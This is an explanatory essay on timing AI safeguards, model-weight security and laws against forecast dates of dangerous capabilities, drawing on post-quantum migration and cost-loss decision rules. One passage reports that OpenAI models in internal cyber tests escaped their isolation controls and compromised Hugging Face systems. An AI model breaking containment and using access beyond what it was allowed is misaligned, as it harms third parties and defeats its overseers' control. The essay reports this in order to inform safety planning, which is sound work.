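# Using forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities to schedule safeguards, security and law

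## Capability thresholds, forecasts and why protections need lead time

Planning by capability forecast means estimating when some AI model will first be able to do a specified dangerous thing, and starting work on defences early enough to have them ready by then. AI companies do this, and so do government testing bodies and lawmakers, usually with less information. The work has to start early because a model can gain a new ability between one release and the next, while defences take months or years to put in place. These defences include software that screens a chatbot's answers for weapons advice, computer security good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, vaccine stockpiles and statutes.

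### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a defined dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator says that a model needs stronger protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of large AI developers, compares such thresholds with limits on training compute and estimated risk. The computing power used in training is simple to measure, but better algorithms can let a small model become dangerous while staying below the limit. A limit on estimated risk would address potential harm more directly. Aviation regulators can set a permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because aircraft have a long record of failures to count, but AI has no such record. Most developers have chosen capability thresholds because an ability is easier to test for than a risk and more closely related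 to actual harm than computing power is. However, as the Forum admits, a test of ability doesn't account for how people will use the model after release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each field of danger. A model is High in biology if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The extra ability is called uplift, and a model that only repeats what the novice could already read in a textbook provides none.

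A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for computer attacks if, without human guidance, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end. The High level is a good deal lower, and a model reaches it if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

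### How safety frameworks attach protections to thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to protections. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had frameworks by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Frameworks usually require a developer to have specific protections in place if a model has a specific capability. Many of these protections are safeguards, which stop or detect misuse of a model, such as classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers), monitoring, and restricted access. Most of the rest are security for the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because a thief who has them can run the model without any safeguards.

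OpenAI's framework requires a High model to have adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has a threshold close to OpenAI's High level in biology. For models past that threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, vetted access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls. The thresholds in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are called Critical Capability Levels. According to the Frontier Model Forum in 2025, Google warned that its adoption of the matching protections might depend on whether other developers adopted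 similar ones.

Some of the protections tied to capability thresholds are therefore firmer commitments than others. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. At the threshold for *novel* biological weapons, for example, the company plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use. For the industry it recommends security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND.

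### Four dates that people confuse

People who ask when AI will reach a threshold may mean any of four dates. The crossing date is when a model first has the ability, and usually nobody sees it happen. The determination date is when a developer or tester concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, or that they can no longer rule it out. The third is the date of public release. The fourth is when the ability becomes available in an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so nobody can withdraw access afterwards.

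OpenAI's model Astra shows how far apart the crossing of a capability threshold, its confirmation and the model's release can be. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. By 1 September the company was sure that it did. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists this among the grounds for calling it the company's first Critical model. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). The company therefore identified the capability about four weeks before release if "cannot rule out" counts, and two days before if only a positive finding does. The threshold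 was crossed at some unrecorded point before the testers established it, and earlier still if another company privately held a comparable model. OpenAI does not control when an open-weight model will match Astra. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to equip defenders before offensive abilities become widely available, and calls the present interval a "defender's window".

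Much of the protective work needs to be finished before a model is released. Security is needed first, because stolen weights are dangerous as soon as the model crosses a capability threshold, even if nobody has tested for it. A model can also do damage before any customer uses it. In mid-2026, during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Astra was not involved.) Safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until release. Defences that do not depend on the developer, such as repaired software in hospitals and power companies, may be able to wait until the capability is widely available, provided that nobody steals the weights sooner.

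### Predicting the crossing date

Forecasters have roughly three ways to predict when AI will cross a capability threshold. They can extend a trend in test scores or computing power, survey experts (the Frontier Model Forum lists both forecasting studies and surveys among the tools in use), or, if they work for a developer, examine unreleased models. Unreleased models provide the best evidence, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to get. None of these methods gives an exact date. If the best score on a test rises ten points a year, and specialists place the dangerous ability 15 to 30 points above today's best, the crossing is one and a half to three years away, assuming the trend holds. Experts also disagree with one another, and even developers are unsure how close their own models are to a threshold. Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 its techniques could not predict that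 distance with confidence. By February 2026, the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and found the assessments more subjective than it would like. A forecast should therefore give probabilities for a range of dates, such as a 10% chance of a crossing by next summer and a 50% chance by the summer after.

### Who uses the forecasts

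Three kinds of user have to make decisions based on such a spread. Developers must decide when to introduce safeguards and security measures. Introducing them all at once would be safest, but it is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Some developers now publish target dates for their protections. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal, set on 19 February 2026, to build an internal method of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons classifiers. The method was to match everything that outside participants in the company's reward programme could find. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal by 1 January 2027, and met it on 6 October 2026.

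Testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, must start designing new tests before the old ones stop being useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Testers can't tell from a perfect score how much further the ability extends, and OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI had to build a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. An institute that starts designing a harder test only when the old one is no longer useful will have no suitable test ready when a developer needs a determination.

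Regulators must decide when laws and standards should take effect. Some rules already exist, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for developers to estimate when their models will reach higher tiers of risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit both. Other rules are only proposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Legislators who favor this outline would still have to decide when the duties should begin, without having seen the models they would cover.

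### Why the warning is often too short

In one report, the Frontier Model Forum presents the conditional form of safety frameworks as a way to avoid both spending on safeguards too early and delaying them once capabilities approach a threshold. This works only if developers can build the protections in less time than a model takes to go from approaching the threshold to reaching it. In the same report, the Forum warns that these risks typically lack adequate warning signs and that developers may not have time to react. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless someone starts work before the condition is met.

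Limited evidence suggests that reaching one capability threshold gives months of warning before the next. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it could not rule out Critical capability. It therefore had about six months for any work that it planned to start at High and finish before Critical.

Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a threshold, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). A fixed buffer like this gives less time when progress is faster. A footnote in Anthropic's current policy uses, purely as an illustration, a year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts log 6 / log 9 of a year, or about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, so that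 the yearly gain is 81-fold, the same buffer lasts about five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because it considered the science of testing too immature to determine what the buffer should be.

Safeguards can take many months to build. Anthropic was already building its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to carry them. The classifier-testing goal in its roadmap, which covered only one part of its safeguards, took more than seven months. OpenAI acknowledges the need for lead time in the case of AI that speeds up AI research. It explains its High threshold there as the point by which it must already have made significant progress on the large investments required at the Critical threshold.

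Astra's safeguards also needed lead time. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a release that it judged safe in four weeks, but it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. It also gained time by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, stopping internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, and holding its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, and required a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by 18 August the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

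Developers can thus pause to make up for a lack of lead time, and they have begun to do so more. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing is an imperfect substitute for lead time. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Pausing is also available only to whoever holds the model. A health ministry ordering vaccines or a parliament drafting a statute cannot delay a training run while it catches up, so it has to start work based on a forecast.

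## Working back from a predicted date to a start date

A planner with a forecast and a list of defences still has to decide when to begin each one. The calculation is a subtraction:

latest start date = ready date − lead time − buffer

The ready date is the day by which the protection has to work, and the planner chooses it using the forecast. Lead time is the time from a decision to a working protection. The buffer is spare time in case something goes wrong, though safety frameworks often keep a margin of capability instead. Security for a model's weights has an earlier ready date than safeguards against misuse by customers.

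Suppose forecasters put the median crossing date 18 months away, meaning that they think an earlier crossing is as likely as a later one. They also see a 10% chance of a crossing within 8 months, which is the 10th percentile. The protection takes 9 months to build. If it must be ready by the median date, work must start in 9 months (18 − 9 = 9). If it must be ready by the 10th percentile, work should have started a month ago (8 − 9 = −1). Adding a two-month buffer would move the two start dates to seven months from now and three months ago.

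Both plans use the same forecast for the same project, yet their start dates are ten months apart. A planner who waits the full nine months also accepts an even chance of being late, which is easy to forget when people quote a forecast as a single date. Which percentile to use depends on how the harm from being late compares with the harm from being early.

A start date in the past is still useful because the planner can use it to work out how long a model might have the ability before the protection is ready. If work begins today and the crossing comes at the 10th percentile, that gap will last one month. The planner can try to shorten the project or arrange a stopgap for that month, and a developer can also hold the model back.

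### What makes up the lead time

Lead time covers design, building, testing and rollout, some of which can happen in parallel. The table gives an invented breakdown of the nine-month project, assuming the protection is a classifier backed by human reviewers.

| Step | Months | Can start when |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | The company decides to go ahead |
| Building | 4 | Design is complete |
| Writing the tests | 2 | Design is complete |
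| Hiring and training reviewers | 3 | Design is complete |
| Testing and repairs | 2 | The classifier and the tests are both ready |
| Rollout | 1 | Testing is over and the reviewers are trained |

The steps add up to 14 months of work, but the project takes nine because the tests and the reviewers can be ready before the classifier is. The project's length depends on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which project managers call the critical path. Here, those steps are design, building, testing and rollout. Writing the tests faster would not shorten the project. Hiring could take up to six months without delaying the project, but if it took seven months, it would become part of the longest chain and the project would take ten.

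Finishing one step early can also change the start date. If the company had already finished the design, the remaining lead time would be seven months, and even a plan based on the 10th percentile would leave a month before building had to start. Design usually costs little compared with the later steps, so a company can reasonably pay for it on a weaker forecast than it would require for the rest.

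### When the lead time is also uncertain

The nine-month lead time is also a forecast. If the crossing is T months away and the lead time is L months, a team that starts s months from now will be late when s + L > T, or equivalently when T − L < s. The planner therefore needs the distribution of the gap T − L, not just separate forecasts of T and L. If the planner will accept a 10% chance of being late, the latest start date is the 10th percentile of that gap, counted in months from now.

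The two dates in the example can be fitted with a lognormal distribution, a smooth curve with a long tail of late dates. If the project starts today and is certain to take nine months, the chance that the crossing comes before it is finished is about 14%. If the project instead has a 25% chance of taking six months, a 50% chance of taking nine and a 25% chance of taking 15, the risk is 4%, 14% or 39% depending on its length, and about 18% overall. To keep the overall risk at 10%, the team should have started nearly two and a half months ago, compared with one month ago if the project were certain to take nine months.

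Most of the added risk comes from the possible long overrun. If the slow case were 12 months instead of 15, the overall risk would stay at about 14%, almost the same as if the lead time were known for certain. So it helps to estimate how badly a project could overrun as well as how long it will probably take.

This calculation also assumes that T and L are independent, but they may not be. Faster AI progress brings the crossing closer, but it may also shorten the project, since AI can write much of the software. But if the crossing is visibly close, companies may all look for the same few specialists at once, which would slow projects when the least time is left. A planner who expects this slowdown should start earlier than the date calculated above.

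### Capability keeps growing during the project

A protection that takes nine months to build will face a more capable model than the one that prompted it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes about half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons double two and a half times in nine months, growing about 5.7-fold. If the best model has a time horizon of one day when the project starts, the best model will have a time horizon of nearly six days when the project ends.

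A time horizon 5.7 times as long doesn't make a model 5.7 times as dangerous, and software tasks provide little direct evidence about biology. But the engineers need to design for the model they expect on the ready date, or for a later one if the protection has to last. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and should then work for a year, the relevant period is 21 months, and on the same trend the time horizon would grow about 57-fold. Few people would trust the trend that far, which is a reason to design safeguards that engineers can update and to run the final tests on the newest model available. OpenAI had about six months between High and possible Critical capability in cybersecurity, so a nine-month project begun at High would have finished about three months after Critical capability might have arrived.

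The trend can change while the work is going on. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would give less than threefold growth over a nine-month project. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that she thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. On the old trend, that gain should have taken roughly eight months.

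The new estimate was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, METR's highest figure for a public model was 27 hours, measured on newer and harder tasks, so Cotra's original median may not have been far off. But a planner can't wait ten months to find out which reading was right. If new evidence moves the median crossing date from 18 months away to 12, the slack in the example drops from nine months to three, and the plan will overstate it until someone recalculates.

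### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers were doing a version of this calculation before AI safety frameworks existed. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but that a large enough quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these methods with ones designed to withstand both kinds of computer. The replacement takes years, and nobody knows when such a quantum computer will arrive.

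The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test, which *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) restates. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years the migration will take, and z the years until someone can break the present code. There is a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years, migrating to new encryption takes five years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 12 years. If the migration starts now, the last record sent under the old encryption, just before the migration ends in year 5, must stay secret until year 15. An eavesdropper who copied that record could read it from year 12, three years too early. The migration would have had to start three years ago to prevent this.

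This is the start-date formula with one more term. The latest start is z − x − y, so the ready date is z − x, well before the code is broken. The formula subtracts x because spies can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already doing this, in an advisory that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. A planner who looked only at z and y would conclude that the hospital had seven years to spare.

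Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, need a different x. An attacker gains nothing from copying a signature today, but a device that will trust the same signing key for 15 years is open to forgery if the code is broken in ten. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026) calculates two margins for each system, one for secrecy and one for signatures. Each margin is the required lifetime plus the migration time minus the years until the code is broken, so a positive margin means the code is broken while the system still depends on it. The paper uses 5, 10 and 15 years as scenarios, not predictions. With a required lifetime of seven years and a migration of four, the margins are plus six, plus one and minus four, so the system is safe only in the 15-year scenario.

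Mosca's rule assumes all three numbers are known. *GAUGE* (2026) shows that this is the special case, without uncertainty, of a more general problem in which the planner keeps updating the probability that the code-breaking machine has arrived and migrates once that probability passes a limit. Any official deadline therefore implies a percentile of the forecast arrival date, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. Setting a date to end the old encryption means accepting some probability that the machine will arrive too soon, and that probability is higher for data that must stay secret for longer.

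### The post-quantum migration

*Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order of 22 June, requires US federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for agreeing encryption keys by 31 December 2030, and for signatures by 31 December 2031. The earlier deadline for keys fits Mosca's inequality, because attackers can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists, but can't use one to forge signatures until then. Under a separate timetable, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

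Press accounts of the order differ. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that it moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the earlier dates are for priority systems and that agencies still have until 2035 to finish. The order's text supports Matishak and Martin on the earlier dates, since 2030 and 2031 apply only to high-value and high-impact systems, but it doesn't mention 2035.

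Whether 2030 is early enough depends on how long the data must stay secret. The GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, says some experts expect a code-breaking quantum computer within 10 to 20 years, or roughly between 2036 and 2046. If those experts are right, a message sent under the old encryption at the end of 2030 is safe if it must stay secret for only five years. A message that must stay secret for 20 years needs protection until the end of 2050, after that range ends.

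The order gives agencies four and a half years to migrate key agreement in priority systems, and much of the preparation runs in parallel. Agencies had 30 days to name someone to lead the work. The White House budget office had 90 days to issue instructions and issued them in two days, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a client note from the law firm Wiley. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the encryption standards, has 180 days to start a trial migration on some of its own systems and until the end of 2027 to finish it. Within the same 180 days, it must also speed up its approval process for new encryption products. If agencies waited for the trial results before starting, they would have three years left.

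The weak point in this calculation is y, the time migration takes. GAO examined 24 agencies and found that none had fully carried out the preparatory work, partly because they lacked cryptographic expertise and procedures for listing which of their systems used vulnerable encryption. Without that list, an agency can't estimate how long its migration will take, so it can't work out a start date. The findings may now overstate or understate some agencies' progress, because they come from a restricted report of September 2025 and the public version took another year to prepare.

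The estimate of z then changed for a reason unrelated to quantum computers. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the transition, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither the companies nor the US agencies see an immediate threat to the public, and the companies are withholding their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries.

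z is the time until anyone breaks the code by any method, but most published estimates of it were forecasts of quantum engineering. The planner therefore has to combine the chances of each route succeeding. If there is a 10% chance that a quantum computer breaks a code by some date, and an independent 10% chance that new mathematics does, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. Likewise, a forecast of when one company's AI models will cross a threshold gives too late a date if another company's models, or an older model used in a new way, could cross it first.

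The companies' response also shows how much a lead time can depend on the priority given to the work. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own migration several years from now. They now aim to finish by the middle of 2027, less than seven months after the announcement, and earlier for their critical systems. Presumably other work came first for much of the original period, and an organisation can choose to remove that kind of delay. But this is only a plan so far, and the two companies have money, skilled engineers and control over most of what they need to change. A hospital or water company that depends on its suppliers has much less room to speed up. Otto reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, still recommended "a measured approach" for most users, while urging organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to bring their schedules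 forward.

Some equipment can't be migrated at all. The NSA warned that hardware bought now without quantum-resistant protection could need costly replacement later. Matishak and Martin report that the agency's guidance suggests using longer keys with existing methods as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change over.

The replacement methods may need replacing as well. A few days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic found no practical way to break them but said it was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Security specialists therefore recommend "crypto-agility", which means knowing where each encryption method is used and being able to swap it without rebuilding the system. This adds work to the current migration but shortens the lead time for the next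 one. It does not protect messages that spies have already copied, because the latest start date for protecting those has passed.

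## Weighing the cost of acting early against the cost of acting late

Choosing a percentile of the forecast is like deciding how many newspapers to stock without knowing how many customers will come. Ordering too many wastes money on unsold copies and ordering too few loses sales, so the best order depends on the ratio between those two losses. The best ready date likewise depends on the ratio between the loss from being ready too early and the loss from being ready too late.

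### Choosing the percentile

Let a be the loss from each month of protection before a model crosses the capability threshold, and b the loss from each month without protection afterward. a includes the computing power and staff used, and the frustration of honest users whose questions a classifier refuses. b is the expected harm that protection would have prevented.

Let F be the chance that the crossing comes before the ready date. Putting off the ready date by a month saves a if the crossing is still to come (probability 1 − F) and adds b if it has already happened (probability F). Delay is worthwhile as long as

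(1 − F) × a > F × b

F rises as the ready date moves later, so eventually the two sides become equal. Expected cost is lowest at that point, where

F = a / (a + b)

If b is nine times a, F is 1/10, and the protection should be ready by the 10th percentile of the forecast, which is 8 months away in the running example. If being a month early is as bad as being a month late, F is 1/2, and the planner can aim for the median, 18 months away. The rest of the table comes from a lognormal curve fitted to those two dates.

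| Cost of a late month | Acceptable chance of being late | Ready date |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an early month | 50% | 18 months away |
| 4 times an early month | 20% | 10.6 months away |
| 9 times | 10% | 8 months away |
| 19 times | 5% | 6.4 months away |
| 99 times | 1% | 4.1 months away |

Treating lateness as four times as bad as earliness, rather than equally bad, moves the date more than seven months earlier. Raising that ratio from 4 to 19 moves it only about four more months. So a planner who is sure that lateness is much worse needs only a rough estimate of how much worse.

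Underestimating how costly lateness is relative to earliness also raises the expected cost more than overestimating it. If lateness is nine times as costly, aiming for the median instead of the 10th percentile more than doubles the expected cost, from about 16a to 36a. If the two are equally costly, aiming for the 10th percentile instead of the median raises it by about 40%, from roughly 10a to 14a. But a planner who aims for the 10th percentile should expect to seem to have acted too early most of the time. The protection will be ready before the crossing nine times out of ten, and on this curve it will stand idle for 14 months on average.

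A company can reduce that waste by finishing a protection and leaving it switched off. It still pays for early construction and upkeep, but it doesn't refuse anyone's questions. If this cuts a to a tenth and leaves b unchanged, the acceptable chance of being late falls from 10% to about 1%, and the ready date moves earlier, to about four months from now. This works only if someone notices the crossing in time to turn the protection on.

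### The same rule in weather forecasting

Users of weather forecasts usually face a yes-or-no decision. A fruit grower can pay C to protect an orchard tonight, or do nothing and lose L if there is a frost. If the chance of frost is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the grower should pay for protection when

p > C / L

L includes only the loss that protection would avoid. If heaters would save half the crop, the other half doesn't count. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather prediction, traces this cost-loss model to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977, and gives cost-loss ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. A user with a ratio of 0.05 should therefore act on a 5% chance of a storm, although 19 in 20 such warnings will be false alarms.

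The two rules are equivalent. Suppose a safeguard costs C a month to run and prevents L of harm in each month after the crossing. An early month wastes C, so a = C. A late month allows L of harm but saves the running cost, so b = L − C. Then a/(a + b) is C/L. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) links this ratio to percentiles with a rainfall example, in which a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 should act if the 90th percentile of the rainfall forecast is above zero, because the chance of rain is then at least 10%.

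This works only if events forecast at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Meteorologists can check that against thousands of past forecasts, but AI forecasters have far fewer to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), points out that forecasts of human-level AI have never resolved, so nobody can score them. Some shorter-range forecasts have resolved, and the review cites a 2021–2023 experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which both AI experts and practised forecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. If forecasters still underestimate progress, the date they give as the 10th percentile is really at a higher percentile, and a planner who relies on it will be late more than 10% of the time.

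### Where the arithmetic strains

Some losses happen all at once. A thief who copies a model's weights on the first day has them for good, so security that arrives a week late may be no better than security that arrives a year late. If the expected loss is a single sum K and the monthly early cost is a, the planner should be ready by the date when the chance of a crossing in the coming month, given that none has happened yet, reaches a/K. In the running example, that date is 8 months away if K is 26 times the monthly early cost, and about 4 months away if K is 100 times that cost.

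Other losses start small and then jump. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes pollution that does barely noticeable damage until it passes some unknown level and the damage becomes severe. A planner can't then just put the average delay into the formula, because the average harm across many possible delays may be much larger than the harm from an average delay. Losses from acting early can jump too, since customers may forgive a month of needless refusals but leave after a year of them.

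The rule has a worse problem when a catastrophe is possible. As b grows, a/(a + b) approaches zero, so under the rule the planner should be ready at once, whatever the cost. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this asymmetry to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Breaking b into parts helps. Suppose, for illustration, that a model past the threshold creates a 0.1% chance each month of an attack that does $50 billion of harm, and that a safeguard would prevent 80% of such attacks. Then b is $40 million a month. If early readiness costs $5 million a month, the acceptable chance of being late is 5/45, or 11%, and the ready date is about 8 months away. Someone who thinks the monthly chance is 0.01% gets a b of $4 million, an acceptable chance of 56%, and a ready date nearly 20 months away.

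Both people accept the same forecast, harm and formula. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think disagreements like this one make the method unusable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimating a probability requires either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. AI risk has neither, so estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits lost to a restriction.

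That is a good reason to distrust any precise answer. But a planner who drops the formula still has to choose a date, and the date implies a ratio: how much worse it is to be a month late than a month early. A company that aims for the median forecast date is acting as if the two were equally bad. Inferring the ratio from the date doesn't show what the ratio should be, but it lets people debate the one the company has tacitly chosen.

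The formula also adds up costs regardless of who bears them. Suppose late months are nine times as costly as early ones for society, but the developer bears all of the early cost and only a tenth of the late cost. The developer's own b is then 0.9a, and its best ready date is about 19 months away, 11 months later than society's. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) shows more generally that firms adopt a risky technology inefficiently when they don't bear all of the damage. Officials can instead act too early if the public would blame them for an attack but never hear about the research that a safeguard prevented.

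### The case for planning on short timelines

Sarma and colleagues present this case but don't accept it for every kind of policy. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards while regulation becomes chaotic. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring that they could use anyway.

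Acting too early is also easier to undo than acting too late. A company can loosen an overly strict classifier, but it can't recall stolen weights. A team that starts early can stop if the forecast moves later, but more money often won't help a team that starts late finish sooner. A developer can make up for a late start by holding a model back, as OpenAI did during its work on Astra, but it then loses sales in order to reduce the harm to the public.

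For security and safety policy, the review concludes that planners should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. But it recommends supporting research and training at a steady rate whatever the forecast, and letting governments wait for visible effects on jobs before starting most help for workers, provided that the means of delivering that help already exist.

The conclusion about safety comes from comparing the harm of being surprised by a dangerous capability with the cost of building evaluation infrastructure too soon. That infrastructure is fairly cheap and restricts nobody. The argument is much weaker for a protection that blocks useful research or delays a product for a year, because acting too early then does much more harm.

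### The case for waiting

Waiting can be better than acting now, even when acting now would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, which the company can't recover, and there is a 30% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive this year and do $50 million of avoidable harm. Building the safeguard now has an expected benefit of $15 million, more than its cost. But suppose the company will learn from a new evaluation in three months whether the capability is coming. Waiting then gives it a 70% chance of saving the $10 million, an expected saving of $7 million. If the capability is coming, however, the safeguard will be late. The company should wait if that delay would cost $10 million, because the expected loss is only $3 million, but it should build now if the delay would cost $30 million, because the expected loss of $9 million exceeds the expected saving.

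Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, as does the OECD in its work on cost-benefit analysis. Arrow and Fisher published the original result in 1974, which *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) recounts. They showed that when the consequences of an irreversible development will become clearer with time, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for postponing it.

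People on both sides of the AI debate can use this result, because they disagree about which step is irreversible. Pindyck explains that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on a policy can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but environmental damage may be permanent, which favours acting early. Safeguards involve both kinds, since a developer can't recover the time its engineers spend on them or make stolen weights secret again.

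Whether to act early or late depends as much on how fast people learn as on what they might lose. For climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while acting early is better when learning is slow and tipping points may come quickly. AI doesn't fit either case neatly. Planners learn quickly because new models and test results appear every few months, but the danger may grow just as fast, given that METR's time horizons have been doubling in less than four months.

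Narayanan and Kapoor also favour waiting before imposing restrictions because early rules may lock in the wrong categories. A law that labels all AI used in insurance as high-risk would cover both a system that decides claims and one that only reads scanned forms. Sarma and colleagues add that the cost of complying with premature rules favours large companies over start-ups, and that badly designed limits can cripple tools that defenders need. Legislators can correct such mistakes, as the EU did when it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, but companies may already have spent money on complying.

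In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. Such limits fall on companies that make tools and on honest users, instead of on attackers. Their historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer for releasing such software. Courts and the executive branch later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They argue that if the controls had lasted, the public would have lost far more than the police gained.

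The two authors concede that testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, and they want governments to use that time to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids. So they object mainly to restrictions, and support early spending on defences that would be useful however AI develops.

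### When waiting makes control harder

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), limits the value of waiting. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight models are an extreme case, because developers can see how people use them only once it is too late to withdraw them.

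Regulators who act early face a version of the same dilemma. They can write a rule most easily before an industry exists, but that is also when they know least about what it should cover. Once the rule is in place, groups such as compliance departments and the firms that sell to them come to depend on it.

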